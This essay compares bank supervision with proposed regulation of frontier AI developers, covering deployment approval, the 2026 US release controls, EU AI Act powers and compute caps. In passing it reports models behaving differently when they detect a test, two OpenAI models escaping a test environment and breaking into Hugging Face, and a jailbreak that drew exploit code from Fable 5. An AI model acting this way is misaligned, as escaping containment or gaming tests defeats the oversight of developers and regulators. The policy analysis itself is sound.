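Limiting deployments by grade fails when a careful company builds a dangerous model. The grade reflects how the company was run at its last examination, but a model's abilities can jump from one version to the next. A developer with excellent managers might overlook such a jump, or notice it and overestimate its safeguards. The supervisor would then have 30 days to find what the company's own staff had missed, and little reason to look hard, because the good grade would have made the company a low priority.

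### Gating by the model's own tests

The alternative is to ignore the developer's grade and judge each model on its own test results. A supervisor, or a laboratory working for it, tests each model for dangerous abilities and for how well its safeguards hold, and the developer can't release a model that does badly. This would catch a dangerous model made by a careful company, if the tests covered that danger.

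But a careless company can pass a test. The supervisor tests a model on one day, with that day's safeguards. A developer with weak security might pass in March and have the model's weights stolen in May. One with an understaffed monitoring team might pass and then fail to notice criminals using the model. Testers may also miss some of a model's capabilities, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI warns in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that benchmark thresholds can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

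Testing everything would also take many people. The European Union's evaluation unit for these models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If six developers each released three models a year, 36 people could spend two staff-years on each model. That would be enough time for three or four investigations the size of METR's at Anthropic, but it would leave nobody to examine updates, new agent features or smaller developers.

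Because the two designs miss different things, a drafter could combine them. Any model above a set level of dangerous ability would need approval, whoever made it. Below that level, a well-graded developer could release a model after notifying the supervisor, while a poorly graded one would still need approval, since the supervisor couldn't rely on its test results or on its ability to respond if something went wrong. If two of the six developers were poorly graded, and a quarter of the others' models were above the set level, the supervisor would have to approve nine models a year instead of 18.

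The combination still depends on setting the threshold correctly. It would also need a quick screening test for every model, because a developer that judges for itself whether its model is dangerous can avoid asking for approval by deciding that it isn't.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Several developers already match their safeguards to what a model can do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

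OpenAI applied the framework to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and concluded that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on the code of the Chromium and Firefox web browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still strengthened the safeguards and released the model in phases because it did not fully trust the threshold.

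Anthropic sold one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. The access a customer gets depends on the safeguards as much as on the model, so a statute that defined deployment only by the model's name would not account for the role of safeguards.

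A supervisor could borrow thresholds from these policies and check whether each company keeps to its own. But each company writes its thresholds, runs the tests and can change both. In February 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy weakened an earlier commitment to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind, partly because competitors had made no such commitment. If examiners graded developers only on whether they kept their commitments, developers could most easily get a good grade by committing to little.

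### The American release controls of 2026

The United States has moved towards testing AI models before release, though it does not grade them and has so far passed no statute on such testing. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers would give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with the government.

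The 30 days therefore come before the trusted-customer stage, not just before public release. The order also specifies that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, export control law, to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive it received on 12 June ordered it to suspend access by any foreign national, including those on its own staff. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

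The dispute was about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

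Anthropic did not object to the government having a power to block unsafe releases, and called for one in statute. It objected to the standard, arguing that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. That objection is convincing on the facts Anthropic gives, but the government's letter contained no details of its concern, so outsiders can't compare the two cases. A written standard would have helped. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun drafting one that scores a jailbreak on four things:

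- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others could find it.

The White House next asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to about 20 partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each partner, while OpenAI says only that it had shared their participation with the government. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

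Officials reject the word "approval". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes one as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release. But Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026), and gives his reasons at more length in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best models can't treat the next request as optional.

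Conner is probably right about the practical effect. OpenAI said publicly that it would have preferred a wider launch, but it complied within days. The effect may not last, because it depends on a threat that a court might remove. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory approval process without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

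The framework is still secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised it in August but did not publish it. In November, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A developer outside the preview therefore can't know which models the framework covers.

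Officials in this system act on tests of a model or reports about one, not on a grade of the company. But they have so much discretion that their opinion of the company can easily affect the decision. Conner points out that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a defence contract. He also imagines a president allowing one party's national committee early access to a model and refusing it to the other. A formal grade would not remove that danger, but it would at least require officials to write down their opinion of a company and give reasons the company could challenge.

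### Speech and the published weights

A US approval rule that covered the release of model weights would also be harder to defend, because a court might treat weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme anyway. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

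The usual protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, must go to court to prevent a showing, and must carry the burden of proof there. Applied to weights, these rules would give the supervisor a short deadline and require it to justify each refusal with evidence about the model. A poor grade alone would probably not be enough, since it describes the developer rather than the model. This is another reason to make approval for weights depend mainly on tests.

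### The European Commission's powers

The AI Act gives the European Union statutory powers over general-purpose AI models. Providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU recently postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

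A provider doesn't need approval to release a model. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the test for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission's AI Office can then act in steps, by demanding documents and access to the model, requiring the provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, having the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, 3 percent is $600 million.

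The European Commission says it prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues", with formal powers in reserve. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a provider can also offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. These commitments resemble the agreement that a bank's parent signs when it stops being well managed, except that a bad grade triggers the bank agreement. The AI Office assigns no grade and looks instead at whether a provider has met its duties and at the risk of the particular model.

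Europe's system is closer to requiring notice than to requiring approval. It would work for hosted models that cause harm gradually, but for models whose weights have been published, a recall would do little more than stop official downloads.

### Delay, safety fixes and rivals

OpenAI's main complaint about the limited release was that it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. This is a real drawback, particularly for a model that finds software flaws, because defenders lose time they could spend fixing them. But the GPT-5.6 delay was 13 days, and the trusted-customer stage can give defenders access first. A supervisor could also run its review while the developer was still finishing its own tests. Routine delays of several months would be much harder to justify, because a developer with a new model every four months might have each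 one overtaken before it went on sale.

A badly drafted approval requirement could also delay safety fixes. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within about two weeks of the June directive. If the law treated every change to a deployed model as a new deployment, a developer with a poor grade would have to leave a known flaw unfixed while it waited for approval. The law should let any developer tighten its safeguards immediately and report the change afterwards. Updates that fix a fault but also make the model more capable are harder to handle. For these, the same rise in test scores that triggers an inspection could also trigger the approval requirement.

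RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, argued in June that limits on releases could slow American innovation and let Chinese competitors win. The usual answer is to apply the limits to every company that sells in the market, wherever it is based, as the EU does. That works for paid services but not for foreign weights that people can download, and the Kimi result suggests that withdrawing an American model sometimes doesn't reduce what the public can do. A supervisor should therefore ask what a model adds to what is already available, which is also the first item in the draft scoring system for jailbreaks. The argument about Chinese competition is weaker when the new model can do something dangerous that no available model can.

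Limiting deployments by grade can also hurt domestic competitors. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large developers had seen the White House framework while open-source developers had mostly been left out. A grade could give established companies a similar advantage, since a new company has no record and would start without the right to release after notice. Publishing the criteria would help, as would offering new developers an examination before their first frontier model is ready.

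### Use inside the company

Limits on public release do not restrict a developer's own use of its models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) in the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Because the harm came from a test, a rule about public release would not have prevented it.

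Such a rule might even increase the risk. A developer that can't sell its newest model can still use it to write code, run experiments and help train the next one. METR estimates that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that this use has become valuable. A developer might accept a long wait for approval and keep its best model for itself, leaving the public and the supervisor further behind the developer.

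Current rules cover internal use only partly. Under Trump's order, the 30 days of government access come before release to trusted partners, so the schedule doesn't apply to a model that never leaves the company. The June directive did affect internal use at Anthropic because it covered foreign employees, but an engineer's nationality has little to do with whether a model is safe to use. The preamble to the EU's AI Act exempts some purely internal uses but says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which leaves room for argument about a model that isn't sold outside the company. A 2025 California law goes furthest. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but they don't have to wait for a response before using a model.

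A graded scheme could control deployment inside the company at the point when a model leaves an isolated test environment and begins to act on the company's real systems, for instance by changing code, starting training runs or handling the logs that staff use to monitor it. A control on the first run would come too early, because the developer has to run the model to test it. A well-graded developer would notify the supervisor when it moved the model out of isolation, while a poorly graded one would have to keep the model isolated until examiners had tried to break the isolation themselves.

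This would be harder to enforce than a rule about public releases, which anyone can see. A developer could describe ordinary use as a long test, and outsiders could find out only from its own logs or employees.

A complete ban on internal use would also take a good tool from a company's security team just when the company's bad grade showed that the team needed one. The supervisor could instead let a poorly graded developer use the model to read code and suggest changes, with a person approving each change before it took effect. If the model produced thousands of changes a day, though, the reviewers would soon approve them unread, so the supervisor would also have to limit how many each reviewer could approve.

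## Limiting growth, from bank asset caps to AI compute caps

Limits on deployment leave a developer free to keep growing, and its next model may need better protection than its last. Bank supervisors have long treated fast growth as a risk in itself, because a bank that adds loans quickly has less time to check borrowers and can outgrow its controls. They can press a bank to slow down, apply a statute that stops growth at banks short of capital, or order a particular bank to stay below a set size.

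### Pressure after a poor grade

A composite rating of 3 or worse does not trigger a statutory cap on a bank's size. FDIC examiners who expect to give such a rating deliver a letter warning against expansion, and the Federal Reserve's policy in SR 14-2 discourages acquisitions and new branches, but neither sets a numerical limit. Formal enforcement orders sometimes set one. An order might bar a bank from increasing its assets by more than 5 percent in a year without its regulator's consent.

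A bank may also slow its growth voluntarily. Its directors may tighten lending after a critical report, and managers who expect examiners back within months have reason to avoid loans the examiners could criticise. Supervisors can therefore get some of the effect of a cap without imposing one, though outsiders can't tell how much pressure they applied.

### The brake on undercapitalised banks

In 1991 Congress created prompt corrective action, which automatically limits a bank's growth based on its capital ratios, not its CAMELS rating. A bank counts as undercapitalised if, for instance, its total capital falls below 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets (assets counted in proportion to their risk) or its core capital falls below 4 percent of its average total assets.

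Such a bank may not let its average total assets in any quarter exceed those of the quarter before, unless it meets all of these conditions:

- its regulator has accepted its plan for restoring capital
- the growth is consistent with that plan
- its ratio of tangible equity to assets is rising fast enough to make it adequately capitalised within a reasonable time.

Suppose a bank has $38 million of core capital and $1 billion of assets, a ratio of 3.8 percent. It can get back to 4 percent by raising $2 million or by shrinking to $950 million. If it grew to $1.1 billion on the same capital, the ratio would fall to about 3.5 percent. The statute prevents growth that would lower the ratio further, but lets the bank grow again once it raises new capital. At lower ratios the regulator has harsher options, such as ordering the bank to shrink. Once tangible equity falls to 2 percent of assets, the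 regulator generally has 90 days to put the bank into receivership or conservatorship.

This rule is a direct restriction in Bergin and Stiroh's sense, because each new loan adds to the losses the thin capital might have to absorb. A bank can also tell from its own accounts whether the rule applies. But capital is often slow to show trouble, because a bank that delays recognising bad loans looks better capitalised than it is.

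Poor ratings can still lead to growth limits indirectly. If a bank has an uncorrected rating of 3 or worse for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity, its regulator may, after notice and a chance for a hearing, apply some of the restrictions for undercapitalised banks, even though the bank's capital is adequate. This is at the regulator's discretion, whereas low capital triggers the restrictions automatically.

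### The Wells Fargo cap

The best-known limit on a bank's growth came from an enforcement order, issued under a legal power that does not depend on a supervisory rating. On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo to stop growing after widespread abuses of consumers, including accounts that staff opened without customers' permission. The Federal Reserve (2018) also announced that the company would replace four directors, and required every current director to sign the order.

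The cap was set at Wells Fargo's total assets at the end of 2017, or $1.95 trillion according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018). It applied to the average of total consolidated assets over the current quarter and the one before, according to the order's wording quoted in MinterEllison's *Wells Fargo to halt growth over governance issues*. The company could therefore have $1.93 trillion in one quarter and $1.97 trillion in the next, so a burst of deposits did not automatically breach the cap. The average could exceed the cap only with prior written approval.

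The cap limited Wells Fargo's total assets, not their mix. The bank could keep taking deposits and making loans, replace mortgages with corporate lending, or expand businesses that earn fees without adding assets, such as managing customers' investments. It also chose to stay somewhat below the limit. By the end of 2018 its assets had fallen 3 percent to $1.895 trillion, according to *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo*. Average loans fell by only $5.5 billion, to $946.3 billion, while average deposits fell by $42.7 billion. The company mostly protected its lending, which the Federal Reserve had no particular reason to restrict, since the abuses had little to do with how much the bank lent.

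To get the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to write plans to improve board oversight and its control of compliance and operational risk, get the Federal Reserve to accept them, carry them out, and have an independent firm review the result. The original deadline for that review was 30 September 2018. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 30 May 2025, seven years and four months after imposing it. *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* kept the other requirements in force, and the company still had to show that its improvements were effective. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the whole enforcement action in March 2026, after a second outside review.

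Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) calls the cap unprecedented and reports that the company's shares surged when it ended. Investors evidently thought the cap expensive. It is harder to say whether it sped up the repairs, because no similar bank had the same faults and orders without a cap. One might have expected such a costly penalty to produce results in less than seven years. One possible reason for the delay is that the cap was not eased for partial progress, so a company that had done nine-tenths of the work faced the same limit as on the first day.

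Inflation also tightened the cap. US consumer prices rose by about 30 percent while it was in force, so by 2025 the $1.95 trillion was worth about $1.5 trillion in 2018 money. The cap needed an emergency exception during the pandemic. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve excluded loans that Wells Fargo made under two relief programmes, on condition that the company gave up the profits.

The OCC tried a different design in October 2024, when it capped the assets of TD Bank's two US banks at about $434 billion over failures to stop money laundering. The order allowed the OCC to make the banks cut their assets by up to 7 percent if they missed deadlines for fixing those failures. A cap that the regulator can lower gives a firm a reason to act even if it had no plans to grow.

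### Whether poor grades slow lending

Wells Fargo is a single case, and its cap did not come from a rating. Researchers have studied the effect of ratings by comparing lending at many banks.

Kupiec, Lee and Rosenfeld combined supervisors' confidential ratings with the accounts of a large panel of US banks. They found that a poor rating led to a large reduction in loan growth, even after allowing for monetary policy, the bank's capital and liquidity, and losses on its existing loans. The last control matters because a bank with many bad loans might lend less without any push from a supervisor.

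In *Supervisory Ratings and Bank Lending to Small Businesses During the Financial Crisis and Great Recession*, Kiser, Prager and Scott (2016) found weaker growth in small-business lending at banks with worse ratings, after allowing for differences in the banks' financial condition. Small businesses have the fewest alternatives to bank loans. A large company that loses its bank can sell bonds, but a local builder usually can't.

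Neither study can completely separate the effect of the grade from the effect of the weakness that caused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that loans grow by 6 percent a year at well-graded banks and shrink by 4 percent at downgraded ones, a gap of 10 points. Thin capital and visible bad loans might explain five of those points. A local recession, which hurts the bank's accounts and also reduces demand for loans, might explain two more. The remaining three could be the effect of the grade, or of problems that examiners saw but the accounts don't show. For example, if examiners downgraded a bank because its best lending officers had just left, its lending would have fallen whatever grade they gave.

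Beyhaghi and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the grade, because a bank assigned a strict examiner receives a worse grade for reasons unrelated to its health. Harshly graded banks also lent less. The three studies together make it likely that a poor grade slows a bank's growth, but they do not establish whether the lost loans were mostly bad ones that the bank was right to refuse or good ones that sound borrowers needed.

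The effect of a poor grade would be harder to identify for AI developers than for banks. A supervisor with six developers would not have data on thousands of firms, or enough examiners to compare strict ones with lenient ones, so it could see a developer slow down after a poor grade and never learn why.

### Which compute to cap

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a bank's total assets is its computing power, which it needs to train models, run experiments and serve customers. That computing power is growing far faster than any bank's assets. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

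A compute cap could apply to the largest training run, to all of a developer's computing, or to one use of it.

| What the cap limits | What it would slow | Best evidence of compliance | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | The next large model | The developer's training logs | Training an old model further and calling it an update |
| Total compute | Everything, including service to customers | Chip counts and cloud bills | Having a partner do the work on its own computers |
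| Compute for AI research | Work on future models | Job records that evaluators check inside the company | Labelling research as safety work or customer service |
| Compute for running models | Sales, and the use of AI agents | Usage and billing records | Licensing the model to another company that runs it |

A cap on total compute most closely resembles the Wells Fargo asset cap, and it has the same weakness because the company can choose what to give up. A capped developer could cut off some customers and keep all its research going, which would protect its next model but hurt people using the current one.

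Capping only the compute that runs models for customers would be worse, because the developer could move the spare chips into research and build its next model sooner. This kind of cap makes sense for a narrower fault, such as a monitoring team too small to catch criminals among the users, because fewer users would mean fewer missed crimes.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that every developer be required to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable, while the developer keeps most of its revenue and customers keep their service. The figures are tentative, and the proposal is meant to slow the whole industry at a dangerous stage, not to punish one company. But the same idea would work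 for a single developer with a poor grade, probably with a less extreme split.

The proposal's weak point is that safety research is hard to separate from other research, since a better method for understanding a model's mistakes can also help its developer improve it. AI Futures Project would therefore require developers to publish most of the results and code from the safety share. If a company secretly used its safety share to improve its models, competitors could then copy the work. But publication might also expose production methods, and a developer that wanted to protect them would test its safety ideas on older or simpler systems. The group accepts this trade-off and would start with a share of about 5 percent.

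A cap on research compute seems the best fit for a poorly graded developer, although it is the hardest of the four caps to check. It slows the development of future models, which the developer's weak controls are least ready to handle, without cutting off people who depend on the current ones.

### Measuring compute and hiding it

Cloud records are the most independent evidence, because a supervisor could get them from the companies that rent out chips instead of from the developer. Some developers rent most of their compute, which is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute each large developer uses separately from what it owns. Cloud providers bill by the hour, so their records show how many chips a customer had and for how long, but usually not what it did with them. A developer could also spread its work over several providers, rent through a subsidiary,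 or use a foreign provider that ignores the supervisor's requests.

Inspectors could count the chips that a developer owns and check its purchases against the manufacturer's sales. Multiplying the count by the speed of each chip gives a ceiling on total compute, but inspectors could learn little from it about any one training run. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do nearly 10^15 operations per second. If training keeps it 40 percent busy, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with two million such chips could finish the run in a day and a half using all of them, or in three months using 1.6 percent of them. An inspector who knew the chip count to within 5 percent could not tell from the count alone whether the run had taken place.

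Two million is a realistic figure. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Since others used most of the supply, a capped developer would find plenty of partners with chips. The cap would therefore have to count any computing done on the developer's behalf, including work that a partner does in return for a share of the resulting model.

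Only the developer's own records show how it divides its compute between research and customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report this division, and says the company will let outside evaluators verify its figures from inside. This would be an improvement, but the developer still decides how much access the evaluators get, and Anthropic dropped this subject from METR's review. A supervisor enforcing a cap would need a legal right to that information.

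Even if developers keep honest records, a compute cap needs careful definitions. A developer could pay another company to run models that generate training data, then buy the data, so that the computing would be recorded as the other company's service to a customer. AI Futures Project would forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and would rely on embedded auditors and whistleblowers to catch breaches. The cap would also have to specify the numerical precision of the operations it counts, because chips can do more operations per second on less precise numbers, and counts at different precisions are not comparable.

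### A fixed cap and better algorithms

Even if a supervisor could measure every training run perfectly, a cap on the size of runs could still fail, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes training after the initial text-reading stage. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied there that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Even so, a cap of 10^26 operations would not have stopped most of the year's Claude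 models.

Better algorithms would loosen such a cap further. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, then after t years a cap of C operations allows a level of capability that would have required C × g^t operations at the start. To hold capability at its original level, the supervisor would have to lower the cap to C ÷ g^t.

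With a sixfold annual gain, 10^26 operations can achieve after one year what took 6 × 10^26 before. To keep capability constant, the supervisor would have to lower the cap to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. That means halving it about every four and a half months, roughly as often as a developer in the earlier examples produces a new model.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. An earlier estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was about threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It looks at the models that reached an existing level of capability with the least compute, and includes later stages of training.

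| Yearly gain | What 10^26 operations are worth after one year | Cap needed to hold the level after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16-fold | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 6 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

After two years, the caps in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 400, so a drafter would take a very large risk by writing any one of these rates into a statute.

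MIRI's approach is arguably more relevant to a cap, because a supervisor trying to hold capability at a given level needs to know the smallest training run that can reach it. But developers that are catching up can copy methods, and sometimes outputs, from those ahead of them, and a capped developer at the frontier would have fewer developers to copy from.

Some techniques improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the invented example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. If many techniques work like this, a developer under a falling cap would lose some of their benefit as its runs got smaller, so the supervisor would not have to lower the cap as far as the table suggests.

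However, recent data suggest that a December 2025 estimate of progress may already be too low. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Bigger training runs also reduce the loss, so the faster fall does not reflect efficiency alone, and one critic suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss distorts the curve.

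OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting the loss. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute cap, this limit would not loosen as algorithms improved in the first stage of training, but it would miss progress made in later stages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart, and that most of the progress between them came from later training. Kaplan raises the same problem. Loss figures from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into units in its own way and tests on different material.

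A limit on the age of models would avoid the need to count operations. AI Futures Project suggests letting developers use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a much milder version and will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones. If a developer produces a new model every four months, a nine-month limit would keep the models it uses for research at least two behind its latest, while a 14-day wait would take up about an eighth of the cycle. Auditors would have to judge which work counts as AI research, but dates are easier to verify than operations.

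### What a cap could still do

A cap on the largest training run therefore can't hold a developer's models at a fixed level for long. A cap on research compute might still slow the developer considerably, because finding better algorithms also takes compute. Researchers have to test their ideas, and most ideas fail.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

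progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is research compute. He argues that once Anthropic's growing compute is taken into account, AI explains less than half of the recent acceleration, compared with METR's guess of about 80 percent. If he is right, limits on research compute would work better than METR's figure suggests.

The model gives a rough estimate of how much a freeze on compute would slow progress. Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year. If its research compute grew at that rate, a freeze would leave it with half the research compute it had planned after six months and a quarter after a year. With labour unchanged, progress would be 27 percent slower than planned after six months and 46 percent slower after a year. But AI labour also runs on compute. If AI did all the research labour and that labour shrank in proportion,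 progress would be 50 percent slower after six months and 75 percent slower after a year. The actual slowdown would probably be between these estimates, although nobody has tested the model's exponents on a developer under a cap.

This makes a freeze a strong incentive as well as a limit on growth. It would have little effect at first and more each month, as the developer fell further behind its plans. The bank asset cap also became more restrictive, but over years, as prices rose and competitors grew.

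A compute cap would lose some of its benefit because the capped developer would sell the capacity it had ordered but couldn't use, perhaps to a rival, and total AI research might hardly fall. A graded cap is meant to keep growth away from developers with weak controls, so a sale to a better-run rival would be a much smaller problem than a sale to a new company that no supervisor has examined.

Developers have recently paused or delayed training by choice. OpenAI paused training after its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for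 AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards.

A mandatory cap could free people in the same way, since researchers who can't run experiments are easier to move to other work. But Anthropic chose its own repairs and will judge when they are finished. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, calls stopping development altogether infeasible and undesirable, but asks for a law with speed limits. He considers six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, a six-month cap would be severe, and one as long as Wells Fargo's would last longer than 22 generations of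 models.

An AI cap should therefore be short and specific. The supervisor could set it at the developer's own average research compute over the past two quarters, following the Wells Fargo order, because a single industry-wide limit would be too loose for some developers and impossible for others to meet. The cap should exempt security work and monitoring of existing models, or it would hinder the repairs it was meant to encourage. The order should list each repair and allow some growth when examiners verify one, so that the developer has a reason to finish the easy repairs quickly. The cap should lapse after perhaps six months unless the supervisor renews it on fresh evidence, including tests of the developer's newest internal model. If that model had improved sharply under the cap, the supervisor would know that the limit was too loose or that the developer was evading it.

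AI Futures Project thinks limits based on outside assessors' estimates of risk would be best if done well, but warns that a government could use them against a company it dislikes. A compute limit that applies equally to every frontier company is harder to abuse this way than a cap that depends on a grade, since a grade is a judgment about one company.

In prompt corrective action, Congress tied limits on a bank's growth to a capital ratio that the bank can calculate for itself. An AI law could do the same with, for example, the share of AI agents' actions on the developer's own systems that pass through working monitors. A developer below the minimum share could not increase its research compute until it had an accepted plan and the share was rising. If the minimum were above 90%, a developer that monitored 900,000 of its agents' million daily actions would have to extend its monitoring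 before it could add compute. A developer could game the ratio by installing monitors that flag nothing, so examiners would need to plant harmful actions occasionally and count how many the monitors caught.

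## Ways that consequences attached to grades go wrong

A limit tied to a grade takes effect only when examiners change the grade, whereas one tied to a ratio applies as soon as the ratio falls. At Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), examiners took so long to change the grade that the consequences had little time to work.

### Consequences that come too late

SVB was a California bank that mainly served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when its customers were raising money easily, and it invested much of their deposits in long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and customers began to withdraw money. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. They had good reason to hurry, since 94 percent of the deposits were uninsured,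 according to Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*. The state regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

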